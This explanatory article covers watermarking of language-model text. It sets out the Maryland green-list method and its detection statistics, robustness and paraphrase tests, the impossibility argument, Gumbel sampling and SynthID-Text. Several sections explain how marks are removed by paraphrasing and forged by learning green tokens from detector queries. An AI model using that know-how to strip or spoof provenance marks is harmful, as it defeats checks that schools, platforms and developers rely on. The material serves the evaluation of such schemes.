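# Watermarking text from language models: the 2023 Maryland method, its tests, and the promises and laws that followed

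## How the 2023 Maryland method marks text and detects the mark

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the words a language model writes. Readers do not notice it, but a program with the right secret number, called the key, can detect it. Schools and social media platforms might use watermarks to recognise machine-written essays or posts, and AI companies might use them to keep machine-written text out of the training data for their next models. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced that he was working on a watermark with OpenAI, but he gave few details. In January 2023 six researchers at the University of Maryland published a complete method, with a statistical test and experiments, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before each word, their method divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part and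 makes the model more likely to choose a green word. To detect the mark, a program counts the green words in a text. Researchers still compare newer methods with this one.

### From logits to tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 or more of them. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

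The random draw matters more for some words than for others. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and chance decides which. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica". Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, so it is high in the weather sentence and close to zero in the Newton one. A watermark needs entropy because it works by replacing or tilting the random draw.

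Commercial AI detectors such as Pangram have no key and instead judge from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. That puts people with an unusual style at risk of being wrongly flagged. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The problem persists, though Schnell notes that those figures may not hold for current products. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT and got false positive rates (the share of human texts wrongly flagged) from 0% to 100%. When human editors polished the manuscripts, one detector's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% while another's rose from 19.9% to 27.3%.

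Provenance metadata is a third approach. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers and photo editors also use, a program attaches a cryptographically signed note to a file, recording where the file came from, without changing the content. Plain text has no place to store such a note. Copying a paragraph out of a file also loses the note, whereas a watermark is copied with the text because it consists of the choice of words.

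### Banning red tokens, or favouring green ones

The Maryland authors begin with a strict version, the hard rule. To write each token, the program does the following:

1. It feeds the previous token into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
2. It uses that number to start a random number generator.
3. With the generator, it splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list of equal size.
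4. It draws the next token from the green list only.

The lists change whenever the previous token does, and they look random. But anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild them from the finished text without running the model. A person who writes without knowing the lists will choose a red token about half the time, so their chance of writing 16 tokens in a row with no red ones is 1 in 2^16, or about 1 in 65,000.

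The hard rule damages text where entropy is low. In many texts, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the program cannot write "Obama" if the word is red at that point.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose a soft rule. The program leaves the red tokens available and adds a constant, δ (delta), to the logit of every green token before it applies softmax. This multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. The rule has a large effect when several tokens are plausible, but little when one is nearly certain. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red, and each had a probability of 50%, "grey" now comes up 88% of the time. If "Mathematica" is red and had a probability of 99.9%, with the remaining 0.1% on green tokens, it still comes up 99.3% of the time.

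The share of the vocabulary on the green list, called γ (gamma), is also adjustable. It was one half in the examples so far.

### Counting the green tokens

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists position by position and counts the green tokens. It then asks how surprising that count would be in a text whose writer knew nothing of the lists. The answer is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what unmarked text would give:

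z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text in tokens. The term γT is the green count expected by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation of the green count. The formula does not contain δ, so a company can apply a stronger push to prose than to code and use the same detector for both.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" gives the example of a marked passage of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. The expected number of green tokens by chance is 36 × 0.25 = 9, but the passage has 28. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.6, so the count is (28 − 9) / 2.6, or about 7.3, standard deviations above chance. The paper's figure gives 7.4. The paper puts the probability of such a count in unmarked text at about 6 in 100 trillion. An unmarked passage of 56 tokens from the same prompt was 0.31 standard deviations above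 its expected count.

Whoever runs the detector must choose the score above which a text counts as marked. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" mostly uses a threshold of z = 4. If the counts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts will exceed it.

This reasoning does not depend on writing style, because a random number generator picks the lists. A non-native speaker and a novelist should both use green tokens at the rate γ. The follow-up paper *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) argues that style detectors fail because they lack a mathematical description of how machine text differs from human text. A watermark adds a small difference that is known exactly.

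### What each setting costs

Raising the bias δ makes the mark easier to detect but the text worse. When one token has nearly all the probability, δ has almost no effect, and when all tokens are equally likely, choosing from a random green list does no harm. At moderate entropy, between these extremes, the bias can promote a worse word. For this reason, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, class the method as "distortion-based" and contrast it with later schemes that leave the probabilities unchanged and alter only the source of randomness.

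In two studies, the mark reduced quality more for small models than for large ones. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested models of three sizes on six benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and coding. With the green-list mark, the smallest model's average score fell from 20.5 to 19.1 and the largest model's from 32.6 to 32.2. Molenda, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *WaterJudge*, used another language model to compare marked and unmarked summaries, with a score of 0.5 meaning no preference. At the most extreme settings, the score fell to 0.28 for a small summarising model but only to 0.44 for one about eighteen times larger. At some other settings, the larger model's mark could be detected well with almost no loss of quality.

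When the green share γ is small, few tokens are green by chance, so the mark can be detected in a shorter text. However, the program then favours a narrower set of words. In the Maryland tests, a green share of 0.1 gave some of the best combinations of strong marking and fluent text. Molenda and colleagues also found that small green lists harmed translations less than large ones at equal detectability.

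The number of earlier tokens in the hash, h, is 1 in the basic method, which makes the lists easy to learn. An outsider can collect many passages containing the same token and tabulate which tokens follow it more often than expected. Mapping every list by brute force takes about V^(1+h) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. For 50,000 tokens and h = 1, that is 2.5 billion, though an outsider can learn a useful part of the lists from far fewer. Each further token in the hash multiplies the number needed by 50,000.

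But a wide window makes the mark fragile. If the hash covers five tokens, changing one of them scrambles the lists for the next five positions, which at γ = 0.5 turns about 2.5 more tokens red. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" therefore suggests h = 2 or 3 for the simple version. In a follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues make a wide window less fragile by hashing each of four tokens separately and keeping only the smallest result. An editor who removes two of the four then has a 50% chance of leaving the lists unchanged.

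**A public or a secret key.** If the company publishes the rule, anyone can run the detector, including newspapers, schools and people who want to strip or forge the mark. With a secret key, the hash mixes the key with the earlier tokens, and only the keyholder can rebuild the lists. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) reports that in marked text from the model GPT-2, the green share was 0.62 under the true key and 0.25, the chance rate, under any other. When the key is secret, outsiders must send their texts to the company's detector, and the company must limit how many near-identical queries they make, because each answer reveals a little about the lists. A company can also apply both a public and a secret mark to the same text, or rotate several secret keys. Rotation makes the lists harder to learn, but the detector must try every key and raise its threshold to allow for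 the extra tries.

### How often the detector found the mark

For their main experiment the Maryland group used OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. They took news-like texts from a large web collection, cut off the end of each, and had the model write a new ending of about 200 tokens. The original human endings served as the unmarked comparison. Each combination of settings got about 500 generated texts. The detection rates, with tokens drawn at random in the ordinary way, were these:

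| δ | γ | Detected at z = 4 | Detected at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% |

The bias affects detection far more than the green share does. With a bias of δ = 1, the detector missed about a quarter of the marked texts, or half at a slightly stricter threshold. With δ = 2, it missed one or two in a hundred.

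Beam search follows several possible continuations and keeps the best overall, so it finds wordings that are both fluent and rich in green tokens. It helped the weak mark most. With eight continuations, detection at δ = 1 and γ = 0.5 rose from 76.7% to 87.3%.

### Text that leaves too little choice

The misses, or false negatives, were mostly low-entropy texts. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* defines a measure, spike entropy, to predict them. It is the sum of p/(1 + mp) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability and m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, spike entropy ranges from about 0.57, when one token has all the probability, to nearly 1, when all tokens are equally likely. With these settings, the paper proves that a marked text of T tokens will contain, on average, at least 0.88 × T × S green tokens, where S is the text's average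 spike entropy.

At the bottom of the entropy scale, this guarantee is T/2 green tokens, the same as the average for unmarked text. The experimental texts averaged 0.807 on the scale, which guarantees an average of about 142 green tokens in 200. The actual average was 159.5, and a score of 4 requires only 129. After the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy was excluded, the detector found the mark in all 375 remaining texts.

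In one of their samples, a passage about the Bee Gees had a spike entropy of 0.68 and scored 12.73. In another, a passage from a sports report had a spike entropy of 0.58, almost the minimum, and scored −1.13, which means it had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance. The model had apparently memorised the report, because the marked version, the unmarked version and the real article all continued with the same sentences. No detector could tell them apart, since the model was repeating a person's words. Rigid templates, such as lists of dates and times, had a similar effect.

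Short factual answers are just as hard to mark. When the model FLAN-UL2 was given trivia questions, its marked answers of 5 to 10 tokens had an average score of only 0.4, which is almost no evidence of a mark. Marking also lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 37.4% to 33.6%. In the follow-up tests, computer code had the weakest marks of any material, and Vicuna, a model trained to follow instructions, produced weaker marks than the base model it was built from.

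That last result matters because the public mostly uses models trained to follow instructions. Fernandez and colleagues tested one such model, Guanaco-7B, on a thousand chatbot prompts with γ = 0.25 and a threshold meant to allow one false positive in 100,000. They detected 41% of the marked texts at δ = 2 and 88% at δ = 4. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 99.4% in the table, because the threshold was stricter and the model was different, but detection rates for chatbots will probably be lower than the table's.

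*More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) reports that low entropy also pushes the share of green tokens back towards chance in three newer watermarks. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta whose detector makes better use of the available signal by giving more weight to tokens at high-entropy positions. To do this, the detector has to run an auxiliary language model over the text.

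### False positives and repeated phrases

The false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 is calculated, and the Maryland experiment used too few human texts to confirm it. At that rate, 500 human texts should produce an average of 0.015 false positives, but finding none in 500 is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.74%. A university that checked 100,000 human essays could expect three false accusations at the calculated rate and 740 at the higher one. The paper is also inconsistent about how many false positives occurred. Its main text reports none in the tabulated runs, but a caption gives the number as at most one per run, and one in 500 would be a rate of 0.2%. Supporting a rate of 3 in 100,000 by observation alone would take about 100,000 human texts without a single error.

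The figure rests on a statistical model that makes two assumptions. One is that the count of green tokens follows the bell curve. For short texts the fit is only rough, and it is worst in the far tail, where the detector operates. In the 36-token example, the exact binomial formula puts the chance of 28 or more green tokens at about 5 in 100 billion, more than 700 times the printed figure. The difference doesn't change the verdict on that passage, but it can matter near the threshold. In their follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that for short texts a false positive rate of 0.1% required a threshold close to 4, while the bell curve gives 3.09.

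The other assumption is that each token is an independent trial, which isn't true of repeated text. The lists depend only on the previous token and the key, so the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that uses his full name thirty times collects thirty green tokens, though the colour was assigned by chance only once. A person's text with enough repetition can therefore pass the threshold. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* describes this problem and proposes counting each pair only once, in both the green count and the length. With a longer hash, the detector does the same for longer sequences. This reduces sensitivity only slightly and can even increase it, because repeated phrases tend to have low entropy and carry little of the mark.

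Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens under ten keys each, which gave a million results for every setting. With the plain z-test, false positives were far more common than the theory predicted. One unmarked entry, on a genus of insects, ended in a long run of line breaks, and the calculated probability of its green count was 10^-21. The exact binomial test brought the measured false-positive rates closer to the calculated ones. When the detector also skipped repeats, the rates matched for every version that hashes at least one earlier token.

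*VOW* (2026), which also counts green tokens, had a similar result, with 6 false positives in a million web texts at a setting where theory predicts 10. A detector that uses an exact test and avoids double counting can therefore achieve very low false positive rates on ordinary text. Whether a particular detector does so depends on details that the answer "watermarked" alone does not include. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) recommends that a detector report its score and threshold, the expected false positive rate, the kind of text used to calibrate it, and the text lengths it supports.

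## Testing whether a mark survives editing and can be forged

Most of the detection rates given so far come from unedited text, but people swap words in a chatbot's output, paste a paragraph of it into a longer document or ask a second model to reword the whole thing. Researchers call a mark robust if a detector can still find it after such edits. In spoofing, or forgery, a text carries the mark although the marked model did not write it.

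### Designing a fair test

The tester first chooses an edit, but edits with the same name can change very different amounts of the text. Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026), in *AutoMark*, tested SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, on English replies from the model Llama-3.1-8B. Their detector found 71% of the marked texts after another model paraphrased them, but only 10% after synonym substitution. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, tried to replace 70% of the words with synonyms and still detected 82% of the marked texts, though with a looser threshold and a different model.

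The tester must also check that the edited text keeps its meaning, since simply deleting the text would also remove the mark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) measures this with a similarity score that runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Its paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) discarded every rewrite that strayed too far from the original meaning or changed too little of the wording, which left only 23% to 35% of their attempts.

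The tester should fix the false positive rate in advance. Han and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score for each edit. F1 combines the share of marked texts found with the share of flagged texts that are marked. When they surrounded a marked passage with ten times as much human text, the detector found 99.5% of the marked texts but also flagged 53% of the unmarked ones. Its F1 score was 0.79, only 0.12 higher than a detector would get by flagging everything.

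Paraphrasing might cause false alarms, so testers should also paraphrase text without the mark. *WoE Wrote It?* includes this control and reports that the detector flagged at most 1.1% of these paraphrases.

A detector's false positive rate can also be correct on average over all keys but wrong for the one key a company uses. Gloaguen and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately bad detector that sorts the vocabulary at random into a hundred classes and flags any text whose last token is in the first class. It flags 1% of texts on average over keys, but nearly all human-written text under a key that puts the full stop in the first class. The configurations of SynthID-Text and Aaronson's watermark that the researchers tested failed their check for this fault, so the researchers report the worst result from five keys.

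### Why a high AUC can hide weak detection

Many papers summarise robustness with the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC equals the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. No school would use a detector that flagged 30% of honest essays, but the average gives that rate the same weight as any other. False positive rates below 1%, which a school might accept, contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC.

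If the scores of unmarked texts and of edited marked texts follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 means that the centres of the curves are 1.8 standard deviations apart. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate would then detect about 30% of the edited marked texts, and one with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would detect fewer than 1%.

Real scores only roughly follow this pattern. Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, paraphrased text marked with the Maryland method and measured an AUC of 0.90. The detector found 47.5% of the texts at a 1% false positive rate. Another watermark in the same test had an AUC of only 0.63 but a detection rate of 40.5%. The AUC is therefore also a poor guide to which of two marks works better in practice.

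### The Maryland group's tests of 2023

In their June 2023 follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues marked text from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. They then reworded it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and with Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing. The AUC was above 0.999 before the rewording. Afterwards it was above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that had started at 600. In the bell-curve example, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to finding about 20% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo also tended to summarise, cutting the 600-token texts to about 300, which left the detector with less evidence.

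The group also paid 14 graduate students to rewrite marked answers by hand, with prizes for the three best. The students had to remove the mark while keeping the meaning and length, and all of them passed the meaning check. They weakened the mark more than either model did, but the detector could still find it with about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The number of students was small, and some rewrites would need more than 800 tokens.

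Their third test placed marked passages inside human documents. The paper's introduction gives an AUC above 0.95 for 150 marked tokens in a 600-token human text, but its results section gives less than 0.85 for 600-token texts that are one-quarter marked. The choice of detector may explain the gap. If a detector scores the whole document, the surplus of green tokens is the same as in the marked quarter alone, but the standard deviation is twice as large, so the z-score halves. The group's windowed detector avoids this dilution by looking for the stretch of text with the highest score, but it needs a higher threshold because checking many stretches makes a high score by chance more likely.

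The study compared watermarking with retrieval, in which the company stores everything its model writes and searches those records for a match. Retrieval did as well or better after machine paraphrasing, while watermarking did better when only a small part of a document was machine-written.

### How much edited text a detector needs

Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that a paraphrase almost always keeps some phrases and long words from the original. Some surplus of green tokens therefore survives, and any surplus will show up in a long enough text. Let ε (epsilon) be the surviving surplus relative to chance, so that a text of T tokens has G = γT(1 + ε) green ones. Putting this into the formula for the z-score gives:

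z = γTε / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = ε√(γT / (1 − γ))

Solving for T gives the length at which the average edited text reaches a score of z:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

If z = 4, γ = 0.25 and the surviving surplus is 20% (ε = 0.2), then T = 16 × 0.75 / (0.25 × 0.04) = 1,200 tokens. Chance would produce 300 green tokens in a text of that length, with a standard deviation of 15, and the edited text has 360.

For comparison, the unedited texts in the January 2023 experiment had about 60% more green tokens than chance at γ = 0.5, so the formula gives a needed length of 45 tokens. Because ε is squared, an edit that halves the surplus quadruples the needed length. With ε = 0.1, the needed length would be 4,800 tokens.

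These lengths are also too short for reliable detection. At 1,200 tokens the average edited text just reaches the threshold, so about half of the edited texts still fall below it. Detecting 95% of them would take about 2,500 tokens, which is longer than many student essays. If a paraphraser removes the entire surplus, the test can't detect the mark at any length.

### The argument that any mark can be removed

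Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, set out to prove that this weakness is general. They distinguish two levels of protection. A weak watermark resists a specified set of edits, such as changing a limited number of words. A strong watermark would resist every attacker with realistic computing power, unless the attacker made the text much worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if four premises hold:

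1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
2. The attacker can make small random changes, and a reasonable share of them do not lower the quality.
3. A chain of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and after enough changes the result no longer depends on the starting point. Mathematicians call this mixing.
4. The detector rarely flags a text that was produced without knowledge of the key.

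The attacker makes random changes and keeps those that pass the quality check. After enough steps, the result is in effect a random good answer. Because the attacker never used the key, this answer is as unrelated to it as human writing is, and the detector will flag it only at the false positive rate. The simpler version of the theorem assumes mixing only among answers of at least median quality. With a false positive rate of 10%, it gives the attacker a success rate of about 45%. The full version gives a rate close to 90%, the highest possible.

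The first premise is weaker than it may seem, because the new text need not mean the same as the old one. A talk on the result, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, gives the example of a student who wants an A and doesn't care which essay earns it. The second premise fails when a question has only one acceptable answer, but such an answer can't carry a watermark either. Any usable detector satisfies the fourth premise.

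The third premise is the most doubtful. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested it in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found that mixing is slow, with every text still showing traces of its origin after hundreds of edits. This weakens the theorem as a description of real attacks, but it does not show that marks survive, because a text can resemble its original and still have too few green tokens for the detector to flag it.

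Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack, and the average z-score of text marked with the Maryland method fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 rated the new texts at −0.09 against the originals, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no preference. This rating covers only texts on which the attack succeeded.

A common reply is that an attacker who can rewrite a text equally well may not need the marked model. Zhang and colleagues accept part of this, writing that their attack would be "trivial" if the attacker's own model wrote as well as the marked one. The small model they used in 2023 did not write as well. When it wrote 40 texts without help, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked model's version every time.

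That gap has since closed for everyday writing. Gloaguen and colleagues ran some of their tests on Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model with downloadable weights. They added the watermarks themselves, and anyone else with the weights can leave them out. A person who wants an unmarked essay or product review can start with such a model, so the reply is right for these tasks, and it is a bigger problem for watermarking than the theorem. The marked model still matters where it can do something the open ones can't, such as solve a harder problem. Even then, an open model can paraphrase the answer, as a commenter points out in the online discussion *watermarking considered overrated*.

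Weak watermarks can still be useful. A lot of spam comes from unsophisticated people who would not remove a mark, according to another comment in the same online discussion. The Kempner Institute's *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post about the proof, suggests that weak marks could help AI companies avoid accidentally training on machine-written text.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies disagree widely about how many marks survive a machine paraphrase. Where a study used more than one language, the figures below are for English text.

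| Study | Watermark | Paraphrasing model | False positive rate | Found after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | SynthID-Text, open-source version | Dipper | 23% | 89.5% |
| Ai and He | Maryland method | Dipper | 1% | 31% to 47.5% |
| *VOW* | its own green-list method | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1% | under 10% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | its own method, on two models | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | at most 1.1% | 34.9% and 57.0% |
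| Tamim and Khan | Maryland method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 of 237 texts | 0 of 100 rewrites |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | SynthID-Text, on two models | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 1% | 71% and 68% |

Han and colleagues reported the highest detection rate, but also the highest false positive rate. They tested 200 watermarked texts and 200 human ones, each 200 tokens long, and at their chosen threshold the detector flagged almost a quarter of the human ones. Their detection rate therefore can't be compared with those measured at a 1% false positive rate.

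The *VOW* result is the most striking, because the same method found 99.4% of unedited 200-token texts at a much stricter threshold. It also found more than 85% of sufficiently long texts after a lighter edit, in which a model replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms. Detection also fell below 10% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the paraphrasing model that the Maryland group had used, so the newer model does not explain the drop. *VOW* reuses the Maryland paraphrasing set-up but reports lower AUCs for the Maryland marks than the 2023 study did.

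The source text probably accounts for some of that difference. In 2023 the Maryland group mostly paraphrased web-style text from a base model, while the VOW experiment used answers from a model trained to follow instructions. Such models tend to produce weaker marks. The share of marks that survive an attack can vary widely between models. Tamim and Khan quote a 2025 evaluation, WaterPark, in which the same attack left 85.8% of Maryland marks detectable in text from one model and 33.4% in text from another.

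Tamim and Khan asked whether watermark evidence would hold up in court, testing texts of only 50 tokens. Before any editing, their detectors missed 70% of texts marked with the Maryland method, 83% with Unigram, a variant with one fixed green list, and 80% with the open-source SynthID-Text. These results look the worst, but many misses were to be expected at that length, because by the length formula a score of 4 needs about 45 tokens even with the strong marks of the January 2023 experiment.

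Paraphrasing removed the Maryland and Unigram marks from every text in which the detector had first found them. The SynthID-Text mark was gone from 58 of 59 rewrites. The experiment was smaller than these counts suggest, because it used 30 texts per method and the 100 Maryland rewrites came from only nine of them. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), but this was an open-source version with a fixed threshold, so the result may not apply to Google's own detector.

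Gloaguen and colleagues provide the best evidence that a mark can survive a current paraphraser. They tested 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese replies per model at a fixed false positive rate. Aaronson's watermark and Meta's TextSeal survived in 57% to 70% of the English texts. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash translated replies from Llama-3.1-8B into another language and back, the detector still found SynthID-Text in 84% of the English texts but only 24% of the Chinese ones.

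Better designs help somewhat. In the same study, AI agents invented new watermarks, and the most robust of them survived paraphrasing in 82% to 83% of English texts. Ai and He tie their mark to groups of tokens with similar meanings, so a synonym often falls in the same group as the word it replaces. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected the mark in 54% to 59% of texts after heavy paraphrasing.

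### Why forgery matters more for accusations

Removing a mark lets machine-written text pass as human, which leaves a school no worse off than it was without a watermark, but forging one makes the detector produce evidence against a person or company that did nothing wrong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues similarly consider a false accusation in a classroom serious and the benefit of a correct detection tiny.

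A low false positive rate does not protect against forgery, because it covers only text that passes by chance. The calculation assumes that the writer knew nothing about the key and had not used the detector's results to choose words. *VOW* tests what happens when the second assumption fails. Its forger had no key and wrote with an ordinary unmarked model, but could learn from the detector which word choices counted as green. The forger produced 1,000 texts for each of three green-list detectors. All 1,000 passed for two of the detectors, and 902 passed for the third. By chance, about one text in 100,000 should pass. The forgeries for VOW's own detector were also nearly as fluent as normally marked text.

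This kind of forgery depends on how much the detector reveals. Besides limiting queries, a company can give less detailed answers and watch for suspicious patterns. Watching queries conflicts with privacy, though. VOW lets an organisation check a confidential document without showing it to the company, so the company also can't see when someone is using the detector to build a forgery.

A mark that survives editing can make another kind of forgery easier. Someone can take a long marked answer and change one word so that it gives dangerous advice. Nearly all the green tokens remain, so the detector correctly reports the mark, but the company's model never gave that advice. If the mark survives heavier edits, a forger can change the answer's meaning even more without removing it.

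Text that didn't come from the marked model can also test positive without forgery. Tamim and Khan point to research on models trained on another model's marked output. These models can pick up traces of the mark and reproduce them in their own text. An accuser can also create a false alarm by testing many excerpts or several keys and reporting only the positive result.

Tamim and Khan judged the three methods by the Daubert criteria, which US federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. All three failed the criterion of a known error rate because their measured rates were high and changed with editing and configuration. Forgery makes this criterion even harder to meet. An expert witness can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given score, but the frequency of forgery depends on who has access to the detector and a reason to misuse it.

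## Running a watermark in a public chatbot: SynthID-Text, Claude and ChatGPT

The Maryland method changes how likely each word is. A company that sells a chatbot has reason to avoid this, because any loss of quality may drive customers away. Google and Anthropic therefore chose watermarks of another kind, which keep the model's probabilities and change only how the program draws words from them.

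### Replacing the random draw

Scott Aaronson worked out the first scheme of this kind at OpenAI in 2022. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he proposed replacing the random number that picks each token with one computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. The results look random to anyone without the key, but the keyholder can recompute the numbers from the finished text and check whether the chosen tokens match those numbers more closely than chance would explain.

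In Aaronson's scheme, now often called Gumbel sampling, the key gives every token a number r between 0 and 1. The program picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, the program picks the one with the higher r. If one has 90% and the other 10%, and the likely token's r is 0.6, the program picks the unlikely one only if its r is above about 0.945. Averaged over all keys, the program picks each token with probability exactly p. The detector looks for text whose tokens have unusually high values of r.

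The OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, which needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Aaronson expected the mark to survive a few inserted or deleted words, but not a paraphrase by another AI. He also considered retrieval, which means looking up a text in the company's records, but this could reveal how other people had used the model. A match would also prove little for a text such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

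### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's version is SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, described in the journal *Nature*. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament:

1. The program hashes the last four tokens together with the key to get a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
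3. The program draws candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can come up several times. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates.
4. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher score in each pair, breaking ties at random.
5. The winners meet in the next round, which uses new scores, until one token is left.

Suppose that "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, and that there is one round with two candidates. Both candidates are "grey" a quarter of the time, both are "overcast" a quarter of the time, and half the time there is one of each. If the key scores "grey" 1 and "overcast" 0, "grey" wins every mixed pair, so it comes up 25% + 50% = 75% of the time. The key is equally likely to produce any of four combinations of scores:

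| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | Chance of "grey" | Mean score of the chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Average | | 50% | 0.625 |

Each word keeps its 50% probability on average, but the mean score of the chosen word rises from 0.5, the value for unmarked text, to 0.625. In general, one round raises the mean score by a quarter of the chance that the two candidates differ. A round adds nothing when one word is certain, because the candidates never differ, and only about 0.0005 when one word has a probability of 99.9%.

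Later rounds add less because each round reduces the uncertainty about which token will be chosen. If the first round has raised "grey" to 75%, a second round has a mixed pair only 37.5% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually running them all would require drawing more than a billion candidates for every token, but a program can calculate the resulting probabilities directly. If q is the combined probability of all tokens that score 1 in a round, the round multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − q and that of every other token by 1 − q.

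The simplest detector averages all the scores in a text. A 200-token passage has 200 × 30 = 6,000 scores. For unmarked passages without repeated phrases, the averages center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.0065, so about 1% of such passages would average more than 0.515.

### What "non-distortionary" promises

Researchers had used "non-distortionary" for several different properties, and Dathathri and colleagues defined versions of increasing strength. Under the weakest definition, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random seeds. A stronger definition requires the same for a whole response, and the strongest requires it for a series of responses.

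The tournament meets the weakest definition if every match has exactly two candidates, but not if matches have three. Suppose two words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and there is one round with three candidates. The likely word wins 99.9% of the time if the key scores it higher, 72.9% if the key scores the other word higher, and 90% if they tie. Ties make up two of the four equally likely cases, so the likely word wins 88.2% of the time on average, and the unlikely word's share rises from 10% to 11.8%. Google's researchers call this version distortionary. It gives a stronger mark but somewhat lowers the quality of the text.

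To protect a whole response, the program also leaves a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already served as a seed in that response. Otherwise the key would push the text the same way each time those tokens recurred, which can cause repetitive loops. Google's "non-distortionary" setting guarantees this protection for one response at a time.

The guarantee holds on average over keys, but a company may use one key for a long time. Under that key, "grey" may come up 75% of the time after a particular run of four tokens, in every user's chat. Someone who sends the same prompt many times will therefore get less varied answers, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. The program can reduce this effect by storing seeds from earlier responses, but that makes the mark harder to detect and takes more computation.

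### Google's tests and the Gemini trial

The *Nature* paper tested three small chat models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, on questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the non-distortionary SynthID-Text detected more watermarked texts than Gumbel sampling did at the same text length. Its lead was larger when entropy was low.

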